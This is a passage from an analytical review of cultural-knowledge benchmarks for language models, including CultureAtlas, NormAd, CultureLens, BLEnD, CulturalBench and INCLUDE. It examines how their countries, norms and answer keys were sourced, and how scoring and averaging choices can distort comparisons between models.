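| Vicuna-7B | 66.3 | 58.6 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.7 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| ChatGPT | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 |

Only two of the seven rows show a large disadvantage for low-resource countries. In two others, the low-resource score is higher than the high-resource one. One possible reason is that every true statement comes from Wikipedia, so for a country like Laos, the test leaves out customs that no page describes. Models would be least likely to recognize those customs.

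The large gaps may not be reliable either. In the names of the published Llama-2 files, "hf" refers to the file format of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the chat and chat-hf files contain the same model. Fung and colleagues instead interpret "HF" as training on human feedback, and conclude that such training does not necessarily help. If they used these files, the differences of 15 and 37 points between the versions came from how they ran the test, not from the models' knowledge.

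If half of the statements are true, a model that called every statement true would have an F score of 66.7, with precision of 50 per cent and recall of 100 per cent. Four of the seven rows are below this. ChatGPT's 93.1 is about as high as the share of labels that the judges accepted, so even in early 2024 the test had little room left to distinguish better models.

### Does the second test isolate regional knowledge?

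Fung and colleagues also compared statements that apply generally with statements restricted to a particular group, using only Llama-2 7B:

| Restriction | F, general statements | F, restricted statements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 33.6 | 13.7 | 19.9 |
| Religion | 35.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Region within a country | 35.0 | 22.1 | 12.9 |
| Ethnicity | 35.5 | 27.5 | 8.0 |
| Occupation | 35.0 | 27.3 | 7.7 |

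They conclude that the model lacks fine-grained cultural knowledge. That may well be true, but the comparison does not isolate knowledge of regions. The largest drop is for marital status, and a rule about married people can apply to a whole country. Restrictions of any kind seem to have made the statements harder for this model, perhaps by making sentences longer or more complicated.

The two sets also contain different statements, so they may differ in topic. The same model did better on education and holidays than on clothing and cuisine, so if regional statements are more often about food, the model could score lower on them for that reason alone.

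A different proportion of true statements would also change the scores. Suppose a model accepts 25 per cent of true statements and 10 per cent of false ones. Given 100 true and 100 false statements, it accepts 25 true and 10 false ones, for an F of 37. Given 20 true and 180 false statements, it accepts 5 true and 18 false ones, and F drops to 23, although the model's acceptance rates are the same. Fung and colleagues do not report the proportions. In the red-envelope example, the true statement is about southern China and the false one about China as a whole, so the sets may well be unbalanced.

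The scores don't fit the main results either. When a test combines two sets of statements, its F score must lie between the F scores for the two sets. Llama-2 7B should therefore score between 22.1 and 35.0 on regional and general statements together, but it scores either 41.0 or 56.1 on the main test. The second test must have used a different version of the model, a different prompt or only some of the statements.

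A cleaner test would ask about the same custom at both levels, or make a regional statement false by changing only the region. For example, it could replace "Guangdong" with "Beijing" in the sentence "In Guangdong, married people give red envelopes to unmarried acquaintances." To judge both versions correctly, a model would then need information about where the custom applies.

### Resource tiers in CALM

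*CALM* uses CultureAtlas to test a method of training language models to take account of culture. The paper keeps the three tiers and most of the example countries, but adds the availability of linguistic and digital resources as a separate criterion. It also specifies the Democratic Republic of the Congo where Fung and colleagues have only "Congo", which could mean either of two countries.

Neither criterion sorts the examples well. Serbia is in the tier below Egypt and Iran, although it is richer per person than either. *CALM* characterises the low-resource tier partly by its poorly documented languages, but Serbian is not one of these. The tiers do not reflect the amount of data in CultureAtlas either, since Bhutan has more region-specific sentences than Iran. Neither paper gives a full list of countries, so other researchers cannot reproduce the division exactly.

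*CALM* finds a more regular pattern than the 2024 results. With each of the six underlying models it tests, the score falls from the high tier to the mid tier and again to the low tier, for a total drop of about 4 to 9 points. The best version, which uses Qwen3-32B, scores 92.4, 91.2 and 88.6. This consistency suggests a real difference between the tiers, though the difference could come from the statements as well as the models. If the web check missed more mislabelled statements about Laos than about France, scores for Laos would be lower even for a model that knew both countries equally well.

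The comparison with other models is less informative. *CALM* trains its classifier for the task, while the 2024 models answered without such training. A trained classifier can learn to distinguish Wikipedia's style from that of generated text, so its advantage may not reflect cultural knowledge. The row for "GPT-4" is also identical to the 2024 row for ChatGPT in all twelve figures, so it is almost certainly a relabelled copy. The mislabelling matters because GPT-4 had helped to choose the false statements by removing those it classified as absurd, so it would have been tested on the ones it had classified as believable.

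*CALM* also describes the benchmark using the counts for the whole collection, including 10,000 cities, but the test set has only about 10,000 statements, and many of them are about whole countries.

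## NormAd: a norm test that takes its 75 countries from one reference site

Fung and colleagues found CultureAtlas's places and peoples by having a language model tag sentences from Wikipedia. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used a much simpler method for *NormAd*, taking both countries and norms from one website, the Cultural Atlas, which is a different resource from CultureAtlas. The site teaches Australians about the customs of people who have moved to Australia, so Australian migration largely determines which countries NormAd can test.

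### Michael's empty plate

NormAd consists of 2,633 short stories about eating, visiting, giving gifts and basic etiquette. Each ends with a question about whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable. The answer is "yes", "no" or "neutral", where "neutral" means nothing in the story follows or breaks the norm. The stories never name a country. Researchers supply that context separately and can choose how much to give.

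In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is "no". These are the three levels of context:

| Level | Context for this story | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | that guests in Egypt should leave a little food |
| Country and value | Egypt; respect and appreciation for the host's effort | how a guest in Egypt shows appreciation |
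| Rule | leave a small amount of food to signify abundance and show appreciation | that an empty plate breaks this rule |

The value doesn't settle the answer. Michael finished his food to show appreciation, so a model that combined the value with British table manners would answer "yes". The rule lets a model answer without knowing anything about Egypt, so only the first two levels test knowledge of a country.

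GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from the "Etiquette" pages of the Cultural Atlas. For each country and topic, it wrote three stories for each of the three answers. Rao and colleagues gave it a norm from a country in a different cultural cluster to produce the neutral stories. GPT-4 then checked all the stories, and the team discarded those that failed.

NormAd averages 35 stories per country, but the number varies. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for individual countries, and the percentages are consistent with 21 stories for Fiji and 48 for Sudan. With 21 to 48 stories, a score of about 50 per cent has a standard error of 7 to 11 points, so rankings of individual countries are unreliable.

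Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India also checked 300 of the stories. They compared each story, value and rule with the text of the Cultural Atlas, and on average endorsed 84.2 per cent of what they checked. Under the instructions, they needed no prior knowledge of the countries, so their approval shows that NormAd mostly reproduces the Cultural Atlas faithfully, but not that the site itself is accurate.

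### Why GPT-5 scored below 60 per cent

The original results are now history. These are the scores of two of the better models, as the percentage correct averaged over the three answers:

| Context | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 48 |
| Country | 49 | 54 |
| Country and value | 60 | 58 |
| Rule | 87 | 81 |

Guessing would score 33 per cent. Two graduate students scored 95.6 per cent when given the rule, and people scored over 90 per cent when given the country and value. The second test used only 36 stories, about India, China and South Korea. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped create the stories, but naming the country still raised its score by only five points.

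Later models have not done much better without the rule. Ki and colleagues report that Gemma-2-27B scored 55.8 per cent when given only the country and 79.2 per cent when also given the rule. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.19 per cent with no country and 53.74 per cent with one. It suggests that extensive instruction tuning makes models default to Western norms and respond less to the name of a country.

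Another possible explanation is that a model given only the country cannot tell which rule a neutral story is supposed to be about. In one such story, set in Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The rule is that it is okay to compliment food regardless of personal taste. Sharing a meal has nothing to do with compliments, so the answer key has "neutral". But a model that hasn't seen the rule could sensibly answer "yes" when asked whether Alex behaved acceptably.

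About 31 per cent of the stories are neutral, so a model that judged every other story correctly but never answered "neutral" would score 69 per cent. Failure to answer "neutral" probably accounts for much of the gap between the country and rule levels, so a low score when a model is given only the country is poor evidence that it knows little about that country. It could also explain GPT-5's drop if naming a country made the model more likely to answer "yes" or "no", but testing this would require its scores for each type of story.

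### Who publishes the Cultural Atlas and how it chooses countries

The Australian multicultural broadcaster SBS, International Education Services and Multicultural NSW jointly created the Cultural Atlas in 2016, according to the site's *About* page. Its *Citation Guide* now lists the owner, author and publisher as Mosaica, which SBS's *About us* page describes as an education-technology provider. SBS still approves each profile before publication.

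The choice of countries follows migration to Australia. According to the Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*, the published profiles represent Australia's largest migrant populations in the 2016 census, and new ones appear in order of population size unless community members or organisations help to complete them sooner. SBS's *The Cultural Atlas* (2018) reports that the site covered over 70 countries, which together accounted for more than 96 per cent of the population. That is excellent coverage for a site meant to help Australians get along with their neighbours, but its makers never intended it as a sample of the world's cultures.

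A profile may also give extra attention to a minority religion if many migrants from that country belong to it. Egypt is a likely case, since most people there are Muslims but most of Australia's Egyptian-born residents are Christians. The Cultural Atlas warns that migrants who left decades ago may understand their original country's culture differently from people who live there today.

Rao and colleagues chose the site partly for its "global community interviews" and its validation by experts. However, according to the Cultural Atlas, its community members and researchers are mostly based in Australia. Many of them may have grown up in the cultures they describe. Some of NormBank's annotators may have too, but the Cultural Atlas specifically looked for people with that background.

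### The same 75 countries in CultureLens

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, introduced CultureLens, a dataset of 9,261 scenarios that also covers 75 countries. They took their material directly from the Cultural Atlas rather than from NormAd, which they cite only as earlier work. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted norms from every section of each country's profile.

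NormAd and CultureLens probably cover the same countries, or nearly the same. At least 45 countries are in both, including small ones such as Tonga, Timor-Leste, Malta and Mauritius. The Cultural Atlas reports "over 70" profiles, and if there are fewer than 80, any two selections of 75 must have at least 71 in common.

CultureLens's full list shows how closely it follows Australian migration:

| Region | Countries in CultureLens |
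|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | all except Brunei |
| Pacific islands | Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga |
| West Africa | none |
| Central Africa | none |
| Central Asia | none |
| Caribbean | none |

The list includes four Pacific countries with about 12 million people between them, but leaves out Nigeria and Ghana, even though West Africa has more than 400 million people. Morocco is also missing. Hong Kong, Taiwan and Palestine are among the 75 because the Cultural Atlas follows the categories in Australian government data. The other 72 are United Nations members.

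Testing a model on both datasets therefore adds more questions about the same countries. CultureLens averages 123 scenarios per country, so it can measure a model's knowledge of each one more precisely. But it does not add Nigeria, and any mistake in the Cultural Atlas's profile of Egypt can end up in both answer keys. *Cultural Compass* (2026) also relies indirectly on the Cultural Atlas, since it uses NormAd's norms to look for violations in the responses of Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

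### Does a shared source affect the results?

Unlike NormAd, CultureLens tests what a model does when someone tells it something false about a culture. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The true norm is that people do not open gifts immediately, and the contradictory norm is that they do. Three models had to choose between pairs of options, such as setting the gift aside or opening it. When told only the country, they were right 76 to 87 per cent of the time. Adding the contradictory norm reduced this to between 29 and 44 per cent.

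The drop occurred in all 75 countries, so this result depends little on which countries the dataset covers. The source matters more for another finding. When the models gave advice freely and the prompt named no country, their answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models default to the norms of English-speaking countries. Rao and colleagues had also found that the better models did best on English-speaking countries.

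The two studies do not independently confirm each other. The Cultural Atlas describes how people communicate by comparison with an Australian norm, and its writers presumably include what Australian readers would find unfamiliar. That selection makes norms from Tonga or Iran look more different from Australian habits than a random sample would. A model that defaults to the norms of English-speaking countries would then do worse on such countries, even if it knew them reasonably well. Models probably do have this default, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar American bias with entirely different questions, but its size in CultureLens may partly reflect the use of the Cultural Atlas.

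The same problem affects a test of whether training carries over to new countries. Arif and colleagues trained the models on 67 countries and held back eight. When given only the name of a held-back country, Llama matched the documented norm in 60.2 per cent of its answers before training and 67.0 per cent after. The improvement could come from better cultural reasoning, or from learning what kind of behaviour the Cultural Atlas tends to describe. Testing the models on norms for the eight countries from another source would help to separate these explanations.

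### The case for one edited source

There is still a good argument for relying on the Cultural Atlas, because its editors treat every country in much the same way, which is rare in this field. Its *Our Process* page lists the same steps for each profile: research, interviews with community members, revisions, review by community members and academics, and final approval by SBS. According to Mosaica's *How we write a cultural profile*, each profile has over 10,000 words.

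NormAd and CultureLens cover countries much more evenly than datasets drawn from the open web. CultureLens has about 152 scenarios for each of the five English-speaking countries and 121 for each of the others, while CultureAtlas's region-specific sentences are heavily concentrated on the United States. NormAd and CultureLens are therefore better for comparing a model's knowledge of Tonga and Germany than a larger collection with a handful of sentences about Tonga would be.

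However, the profiles' evidence varies more than their format. Rao and colleagues note that the etiquette topics vary between countries and that some are missing. Mosaica thanks more than 200 community members for interviews, possibly as few as three per profile. The Cultural Atlas profile of Afghanistan also cites other etiquette guides, such as Commisceo Global and Culture Crossing. A new dataset based on one of those guides would look independent of the Cultural Atlas but might repeat some of the same statements.

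Even uniform editing would not add the countries that lack a profile. Arif and colleagues list the single source as a limitation, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that 75 countries are not the whole world and that norms vary within each one. Neither paper points out that the missing countries follow a pattern, so a user might mistake the 75 for a broad cross-section. An average score over NormAd's countries gives Tonga roughly the same weight as India and excludes West Africa.

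## BLEnD, CulturalBench and INCLUDE: questions gathered in the places they describe

NormAd and CultureLens take all their norms from one website made in Australia. Three other datasets from 2024 draw instead on people or documents from each place. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people from 16 places about everyday life. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had people write questions about their own cultures and asked five people from each place to check them. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected questions from local examinations.

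| | BLEnD | CulturalBench | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 13 countries, 3 regions within countries | 45 countries and regions | 52 countries |
| Languages | 13 | English only | 44 |
| Published number of questions | 52,557 | 1,696 | 197,243 |
| Who wrote the questions | people from the places | people from the places, with AI help | mostly exam authorities |
| Whose judgement an answer records | usually five people from the place | five people from the place | the exam authority |

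Many of the questions are not about norms. For example, BLEnD includes one about the most popular indoor sport, and INCLUDE has some on mathematics. CulturalBench is closest to the subject, with topics such as greetings, table manners, gifts and punctuality.

### Family reunions in 16 places

For BLEnD, at least two people from each place suggested questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one country, which left 500. They asked all 500 about every place, in English and in the local language. As in GeoMLAMA, a custom found in a single country can therefore appear only in an answer.

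BLEnD covers both countries and regions within countries. West Java is a province of Indonesia, which the dataset also covers as a whole. Assam is the only part of India included, and Northern Nigeria is the only part of Nigeria. The total is therefore 13 places without the three regions, 15 if each region is assigned to its country, and 16 if the regions are counted separately.

One question asks on which holiday all family members tend to reunite. These are some of the main answers:

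| Place | Answers, with the number of people who gave each |
|---|---|
| United States | Thanksgiving 4, Christmas 2 |
| South Korea | Chuseok (a harvest festival) 5, Lunar New Year 5 |
| North Korea | Chuseok 3, Lunar New Year 2, 1 January 1 |
| Indonesia | Eid al-Fitr 4, Christmas 3, New Year 2 |
| Assam | Bihu 5, Durga Puja 2 |
| Northern Nigeria | Eid 4, Christmas 3 |

Each person could give up to three answers. In the short-answer test, a model's response is correct if it contains any answer that at least one person gave. Eid and Christmas are both correct for Northern Nigeria, which is sensible for a region with Muslims and Christians. But the scoring doesn't depend on how many people gave an answer. For Mexico, 16 September (Independence Day), which one person named, counts as much as Christmas, which all five named.

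A model is more likely to get a question right by luck when more answers are accepted. The average number of accepted answers per question ranges from 2.6 for Ethiopia to 4.7 for Assam. But this doesn't explain the main pattern in the scores. South Korea averages only 2.8, and GPT-4 scored 81 per cent on its questions in Korean, compared with 49 per cent on Assam's in Assamese.

BLEnD also has a multiple-choice test in English, in which the right option is the most common local answer and the wrong ones usually come from other places. Each possible set of three wrong options makes a separate question, so six usable wrong answers turn one question into 20. Iran's 2,135 multiple-choice questions about holidays come from at most 92 originals. Across all topics, Iran has nearly twice as many multiple-choice questions as Mexico, so it gets nearly twice the weight in a simple average. BLEnD's 52,557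 test items are built from 500 questions about each of 16 places.

In BLEnD's now-dated 2024 results, GPT-4 scored 81 per cent on South Korea and 49 per cent on North Korea. Both sets of questions were in Korean, so poor Korean can't explain a gap of that size. Myung and colleagues found that most of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view.

Questions in local languages can also introduce translation errors. One English question asks about a popular weekend activity for a family with a child. The Hausa version asks, roughly, which housework children most like to do at the weekend, and the accepted answers for Northern Nigeria are sweeping and washing, so a model that answers the English version with "visiting relatives" is marked wrong.

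### Four votes out of five

CulturalBench's writers began by describing how their culture differs from mainstream American culture. An AI assistant turned each description into a question with four options, which the writer could then revise to make it harder for GPT-3.5. Each person wrote no more than three to seven questions.

Five people from the country or region then selected every option they considered correct. They could also answer that they did not know or that no option was correct. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five selected the same option. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions.

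One of these asks how diners in Hong Kong's Chinese restaurants signal that they want more water for their tea. The options are to take the lid off the teapot, raise a cup, leave the teapot empty on the table, or point at it. The usual signal is to take off the lid.

People in Guangdong do this too, but a question about it would be less likely to be kept if it were listed under "China". If half of a country's people know a custom, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people know it. If a tenth know it, the chance is about one in 2,000. The rule protects against individual mistakes but removes most regional customs, except where the region has its own entry, as Hong Kong does.

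Chiu and colleagues noticed this problem for the United Kingdom and the United States. They sent some of the rejected questions to narrower groups, such as people living in Wales, but Prolific, their online recruitment platform, did not let them select people this narrowly in most other countries. A few questions name a people within a country, such as one that asks how young Yoruba people in Nigeria traditionally greet their elders (men prostrate themselves and women kneel).

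CulturalBench has 142 questions with more than one right answer, and its rule for them is stricter than BLEnD's, which accepts some eccentric answers. An option needs votes from four of the five people to count as right, so some common answers are marked false even though three people ticked them. By this standard, Christmas would be a wrong answer for family reunions in Northern Nigeria. The comparison is not exact, because people may tick an option that they would not have thought of themselves.

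This matters most in CulturalBench's hard version, where a model must judge each of the four options separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Models averaged 49.6 per cent on questions with one right answer and 20.9 per cent on those with several. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose a single answer. That is plausible, but some of the errors may involve options that two or three local people had accepted.

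The easy version of CulturalBench is multiple choice, and a model can often guess the answer. Chiu and colleagues tested a program that chose the option most closely associated with the country's name, without using the question. It scored 40.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. In a published question about how people in India eat, all four options include "eating with a spoon only", so a model can answer without knowing whether that is true.

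These are scores on the hard version for three models from late 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded:

| Region | Questions | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 243 | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| South Asia | 156 | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| North America | 54 | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| South America | 188 | 51% | 56% | 51% |
| Middle East | 171 | 58% | 51% | 43% |
| North Africa | 75 | 55% | 47% | 52% |
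| West Africa | 34 | 53% | 62% | 71% |
| All 14 regions | 1,696 | 61% | 57% | 57% |

Nigeria is the only country in the West Africa group, and the 18-point gap between o1 and o3-mini there comes from six questions. With an average of 38 questions per country, a score for one country has a standard error of about eight points. Scores for the larger regions are more informative, and all three models did worse on South America than on East Asia.

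Even these comparisons mix place with topic, because the writers chose their own subjects. About 39 per cent of the questions from Italy are about food, while the writers from Israel wrote more about religion. The writers were also told to look for contrasts with the United States, which leaves out many customs that their countries share with it, and the AI assistant was told to supply wrong answers that would fit American culture. A model that defaults to American customs would therefore do worse on CulturalBench than on a random sample of customs. The Australian viewpoint of the Cultural Atlas may similarly exaggerate differences in CultureLens.

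### Driving tests and history exams

Romanou and colleagues collected 1,926 exams for INCLUDE, from school and university papers to professional certificates and driving tests. Native speakers checked 118,606 questions, 60 per cent of the total, against the original documents. They corrected copying errors and removed questions that needed a picture, but they were not asked to decide whether the official answers were true. The remaining questions came from existing datasets, such as ArabicMMLU and TurkishMMLU.

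The dataset has four labels for regional knowledge:

| Label | Share of questions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 34.4% | mathematics, physics |
| Region-explicit | 18.8% | law, accounting, driving licences |
| Cultural | 16.4% | language, national history and literature |
| Region-implicit | 30.4% | world history, management |

The last label is for subjects that may vary between regions in ways that aren't obvious. World history is an example, because schools in different countries may teach the same events differently.

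Romanou and colleagues caution that they labelled each exam by topic rather than each question. A question about Napoleon in an exam called "Armenian history" would therefore count as cultural, as would a grammar exercise in a language exam. The 16.4 per cent amounts to about 32,000 questions. The labels don't show how many of these concern customs or manners, though probably few do, given the subjects.

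The mix of exams also differs between languages, so similar overall scores don't necessarily show similar regional knowledge. INCLUDE's main test has up to 550 questions per language. In Hebrew, 500 come from licence exams, such as driving tests, and 50 from the humanities. In Georgian, all 500 are from the humanities, and in Basque all 500 are from professional exams. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 86 per cent in Hebrew and 88 per cent in Georgian, but its Hebrew score was 89 per cent on the licence questions and about 60 per cent on the humanities.

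History questions allow a fairer comparison because some countries have exams on both their own history and world history. On 11,148 such questions, GPT-4o did better on world history in every language except Telugu. This consistency suggests that the model had less information about local events, although the national history exams may be harder.

INCLUDE covers 52 countries and 44 languages. Romanou and colleagues recorded the country of origin for the questions they collected but published scores by language, so a single Spanish score can cover exams from several countries. The main test has no indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa, although the full collection has 131 questions in Amharic.

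### Who answered for China and Ethiopia

Myung and colleagues recruited people for half of BLEnD's places through Prolific. For the other half, they found five people per place themselves. They published unusually detailed information about both groups:

| Place | People | Lived there all their lives | Master's degree or doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 119 | 76% | 16% |
| Mexico | 86 | 76% | 14% |
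| China | 59 | 2% | 54% |
| Iran | 50 | 8% | 52% |
| Indonesia | 40 | 5% | 48% |
| Ethiopia | 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Assam | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| North Korea | 5 | 0% | 60% |

Nearly everyone who answered for China, Iran and Indonesia had lived abroad, and many may still have been there. Myung and colleagues required people to have spent more than half their lives in the place they answered for, but could not always meet this condition for North Korea, and three of its five respondents had spent less than half their lives there. People who have left a country know far more about it than an American crowdworker would, but may describe customs as they were when they left.

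BLEnD's answers for Ethiopia, a country of more than 120 million people, come from five men under 40 with university degrees. They answered in Amharic, so the answer key may miss customs of Oromo or Somali speakers. All five respondents for Assam were women, and all five for Azerbaijan were under 30. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that respondents for a country sometimes came from the same locality. Five people from one city can all give the same answer even if people elsewhere in the country do things differently.

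Asking many questions doesn't correct for this. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score is only about two points, but that accounts only for the choice of questions, not the choice of people. If the same five people misjudge how older or rural Ethiopians live, their error can affect many answers. Respondents also didn't always know the answer. In Northern Nigeria, an average of nearly two people per question said they didn't.

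CulturalBench's list of countries depends on Prolific even more directly, because Chiu and colleagues included only places with at least ten active workers on the platform. Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, had fewer than 30 workers. Workers also needed English and internet access. More than half of the workers for North Africa were students, and about 99 per cent were under 40. Such a group could easily fail to suggest a custom that mainly grandparents keep up, or to give it the four votes it needed.

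INCLUDE's bias comes from how the exams were collected and from the exams themselves. Romanou and colleagues asked for exams through university student organisations and researchers at their own institution, so coverage depended partly on whom these people knew. The answers are those a ministry or licensing body considers correct. There is no better authority on traffic law, but an official answer about history or religion may leave out how minorities see the same events. Few exams cover everyday etiquette, such as whether a guest should refuse the first offer of food.

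### Fewer countries, better-documented answers

CultureAtlas covers 193 countries, more than four times as many places as CulturalBench and twelve times as many as BLEnD. But its test averages only about 50 statements per country, compared with BLEnD's 500 questions per place. The larger difference is in what users can find out about an answer, which for BLEnD includes how many people gave it and the group's ages, education and years of residence. A CultureAtlas statement about Laos comes with a Wikipedia sentence by unknown editors and a label from a language model.

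Drawing on local judgement also adds places that large reference sources can miss. NormAd and CultureLens include no West African country, while BLEnD and CulturalBench both include Nigeria. Neither of these two comes close to covering all of West Africa, however, and a user who needs Laos or Paraguay has to use a broader dataset, such as CANDLE or CultureAtlas.

The main obstacle to extending the local approach is probably recruitment rather than money. Five people for each of 193 countries would be 965 people, only about one and a half times the 658 who answered BLEnD's questions through Prolific and direct recruitment combined. But it is hard to find them, particularly where few people use crowdsourcing platforms, and to find five who differ in age, region and education. Those differences affect how to score the answers, because an answer from one person may be a mistake or the custom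 of a group that the other four do not belong to. Researchers can use BLEnD's published vote counts to check how much a model's score changes when an answer needs two or three votes, but not to tell whether a single-vote answer is a mistake or a group's custom.

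## Which groups stay uncovered and how the gaps affect test scores

BLEnD, CulturalBench and INCLUDE are three of several hundred datasets about culture, so a place missing from all three may still appear in another. To see what the field as a whole leaves out, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller et al., 2026) audited 277 of these datasets, including tests of stereotypes, hate speech and dialects as well as norms. It compared them with 30.9 billion web documents from collections made for training language models.

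### Gaps in 277 datasets

Two of the researchers read each dataset's documentation and recorded which languages, regions and topics it covers. The 14 topics include norms and morals, four kinds of values, dialects, the context of a conversation and the speakers' goals. Combining them with 19 world regions gives 266 region-topic pairs, and a pair counts as covered if at least one dataset covers it.

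No dataset covers 56 of the combinations (21 per cent). Four regions account for 34 of these gaps:

| Region | Topics without a dataset, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Caribbean | 11 |
| Central America | 10 |
| Central Asia | 7 |
| Middle Africa | 6 |

Conversational context and speakers' goals each lack a dataset in 10 regions. The gap in speakers' goals also affects coverage of manners, because dialogues about politeness fall partly under that category.

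The figure of 21 per cent probably understates the problem. Al Ghussin and colleagues assigned topics to whole datasets, so a dataset with many regions and several topics can count as covering a combination of region and topic on which it has hardly any questions. The exact number also depends on judgement, since the two researchers agreed on at least one label for most datasets but their topic labels overlapped by only 43 per cent on average. They evidently did not credit NormBank with all 160 countries it mentions. The audit lists NormBank under conversational context, a topic for which nine regions have a dataset, and the 160 countries can hardly all lie in those regions.

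All 266 combinations had at least 50 web documents, so a complete lack of text doesn't explain the missing datasets. But these counts are weak evidence that the web describes local customs in each region. The region labels come from web addresses rather than information about the writers, and the automatic topic labels matched the human annotators' consensus only 22 per cent of the time. In the Caribbean, only 5 per cent of the documents are in main languages other than English, so much of the web text about Haiti or Cuba may come from outsiders, as with CANDLE's pages about Laos.

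The audit also covers language-country combinations, 15 per cent of which have no dataset specific to the region. Bosnian in Bosnia is one of them, despite 3 million web documents. Even British English, with 1.33 billion documents, has no dataset on 8 of the 14 topics. Chichewa in Malawi has only 546 documents and lacks both datasets and sufficient web text on every topic.

Datasets that cover few places tend to cover the same ones. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, examined 50 papers that compare at most ten countries or regions. About half include the United States and India, and a third include China. Of the 79 places in these papers, 70 appear five times or fewer.

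### Colombian founding dates in SimpleQA

A place can also appear often in a dataset without being well covered. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) reports a clear case in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. SimpleQA is not about norms, but the same could happen in any dataset whose contributors choose their own subjects.

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, of which 362 (8.4 per cent) concern the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Colombia accounts for 128 of these, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues traced the 117 questions, 2.70 per cent of the test, to one contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South has 234 questions, or 5.41 per cent of the test.

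A model that learned every founding date would gain at most 2.7 points on the whole test, but up to 32 points on the Global South questions. Its developers could then report a large improvement on the Global South even though the model had learned nothing new about Nigeria or Bangladesh. CulturalBench's limit on the number of questions per writer largely prevents this.

Zahra and colleagues also rated SimpleQA on six criteria of cultural responsiveness. These ratings are much less reliable, because the two raters agreed less than expected by chance on two of the criteria. The count of Colombian questions does not depend on these ratings.

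### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test has 700 questions about India, 200 about Morocco and 100 about Laos. These are invented scores for two models:

| | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 700 | 90% | 80% |
| Morocco | 200 | 60% | 75% |
| Laos | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| Average over all questions | | 79% | 78% |
| Average over the three countries | | 63% | 75% |

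Model A answers 630 + 120 + 40 = 790 questions correctly and model B answers 560 + 150 + 70 = 780, so A scores one point higher overall. If each country has equal weight, B scores nearly 12 points higher. Both averages are correct, but someone who used the overall score to choose a model for Laos would choose A, which gets most questions about Laos wrong.

Real datasets can be even more uneven than this. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026), which extends INCLUDE to 91 languages and 86 countries, has 24,102 questions in Persian and 130 in Slovak. An average over all questions would give Persian 185 times the weight of Slovak, so Romanou and colleagues weighted each language equally. Even then, the model with the best average may not be the best for a particular language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average, but another model did better in 36 of the 91 languages. Only 8 of these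 differences were statistically significant, so many of the others may be due to chance.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Their test, CARB, covers ten cultures, each with its own language. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the one with the best average scored highest in only five languages, and the tenth-ranked model scored highest in English.

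The choice of weights may affect comparisons of how equally models serve different countries more than comparisons of their average accuracy. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how accurately models reproduce the values of people in different countries. In one analysis, it compared giving each topic equal weight with giving each question equal weight. The two rankings by average accuracy were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, but the two rankings by how equally the models represented different countries had a correlation of only 0.57.

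### Correct regional answers marked wrong

The answer key itself can also be unfair to part of a country. Madhusudan and colleagues, who compared everyday customs in five regions of India, give examples of how the answers differ:

| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift for new parents | jewellery | bangles | clothes | clothes | jewellery and sweets |
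| Usual time of year for discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Auspicious fabric for celebrations | silk | silk and cotton | no agreement | silk | silk |

A national answer key that gave "jewellery" as the gift would mark "clothes" wrong, although "clothes" is the usual answer in two of the five regions. Such errors would be common, because two regions gave the same answer to only 60 to 68 per cent of the questions for which both had an accepted answer, depending on the pair. A model that answered perfectly for one region would therefore lose 32 to 40 percentage points on these questions if the answer key came from another.

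This figure is probably too high for a test with lenient scoring, because Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. But they left out variation within each region. They dropped 96 of their 611 questions because no region had four people who agreed. Respondents from the East agreed with each other on only 54 per cent of the remaining 515. Five people per region are also too few to show whether a disagreement reflects religion, caste or personal habit.

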